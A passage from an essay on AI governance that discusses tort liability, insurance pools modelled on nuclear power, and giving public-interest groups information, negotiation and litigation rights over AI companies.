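This works badly when the harm exceeds anything the company could pay. In *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024), the legal scholar Gabriel Weil proposed charging companies for the catastrophe in advance, through extra damages in smaller cases. Suppose one kind of carelessness causes accidents that cost $100 million each, and one in 1,000 of them becomes a $2 trillion catastrophe. No company could pay that. But if courts added $2 billion to the damages for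 each smaller accident, the company would face the full expected cost of its carelessness before any catastrophe happened.

Nobody knows the odds that an accident will become a catastrophe. If only one in 100,000 did, the right addition would be $20 million instead of $2 billion, and a jury would have little basis for choosing between them. The US Supreme Court has also said that punitive damages should rarely exceed nine times the actual harm, and $2 billion is 20 times the $100 million in actual harm. The method also fails completely if the first serious accident is the catastrophe.

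Compulsory insurance would give a third party, the insurer, a reason to check the company's precautions. But the fire insurers who wrote America's model building code had seen thousands of fires, and nobody has comparable records of AI disasters. Insurers can also refuse to provide cover. The Financial Times reported in November 2025 that several large American insurers had asked regulators for permission to exclude AI claims from policies they sell to companies.

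The insurance system for American nuclear power is a partial solution. The law requires each plant to buy private insurance, and if an accident costs more than that covers, the owners of all the country's reactors share the excess, up to a total of about $16 billion. A similar pool would give each AI company a financial reason to worry about its competitors' safety. But the nuclear law also caps the industry's liability at that total, so the public bears much of the risk of the worst accidents. An AI catastrophe could cost far more than $16 billion, so safety rules would still be needed alongside insurance.

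### Giving the public a seat

In *Responsive Regulation* (1992), the legal scholar Ian Ayres and the criminologist John Braithwaite start from an awkward fact about regulators. They do their best work when they know a company well and can settle problems by agreement, but the same closeness makes it easy for the company to capture them. Ayres and Braithwaite would keep the closeness and add a third party, a public-interest group with three rights:

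1. It sees all the information that the regulator sees.
2. It has a seat at the table when the regulator and the company negotiate.
3. It can sue or prosecute a company that breaks the rules, just as the regulator can.

A company that wanted leniency would then have to win over the group as well as the regulator. It might win over both, so Ayres and Braithwaite want the position to be contestable, meaning another group can take over from one that has become too lenient.

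American AI policy currently works almost the other way round. In August, according to Gizmodo, the White House privately briefed industry leaders on its new voluntary framework for reviewing models, which it has not published. Groups from the left and the right had to write a letter asking to see it, according to Semafor's *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* (2026).

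Many others could write the rules. Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and other groups, ranging from Consumer Reports to the Institute for Family Studies, wrote to the Senate in September. They asked for safety standards set by the government, mandatory independent audits and the preservation of state laws. They also said that neither the public nor lawmakers have meaningful insight into what AI models can do.

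Giving such groups the right to see test results would be hard, because some results could help a terrorist or a rival company. A few of their staff could get security clearance and read the results in confidence, and be allowed to say publicly that something was wrong without saying what. The right to take part in decisions would matter most when a company asked to weaken its safety framework, which outsiders now learn about afterwards. The right to sue is the most familiar. The Clean Air Act has let American citizens take polluters to court since 1970.

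The groups would also need money to hire people who understand the evidence. California already pays consumer groups for useful work in cases about electricity companies and recovers the cost from the companies' customers. The state decides who gets paid, so the groups don't have to please the companies.

Public-interest groups have interests of their own. They depend on donors, and a group founded to warn about catastrophe may find it hard to admit that a particular model is safe. A zealous group could also block sensible compromises. It would therefore be better to have at least two groups with different concerns. A safety group would notice a clause that let a dangerous model through, and a group of open-source developers would notice one that served only to keep them out of the market.
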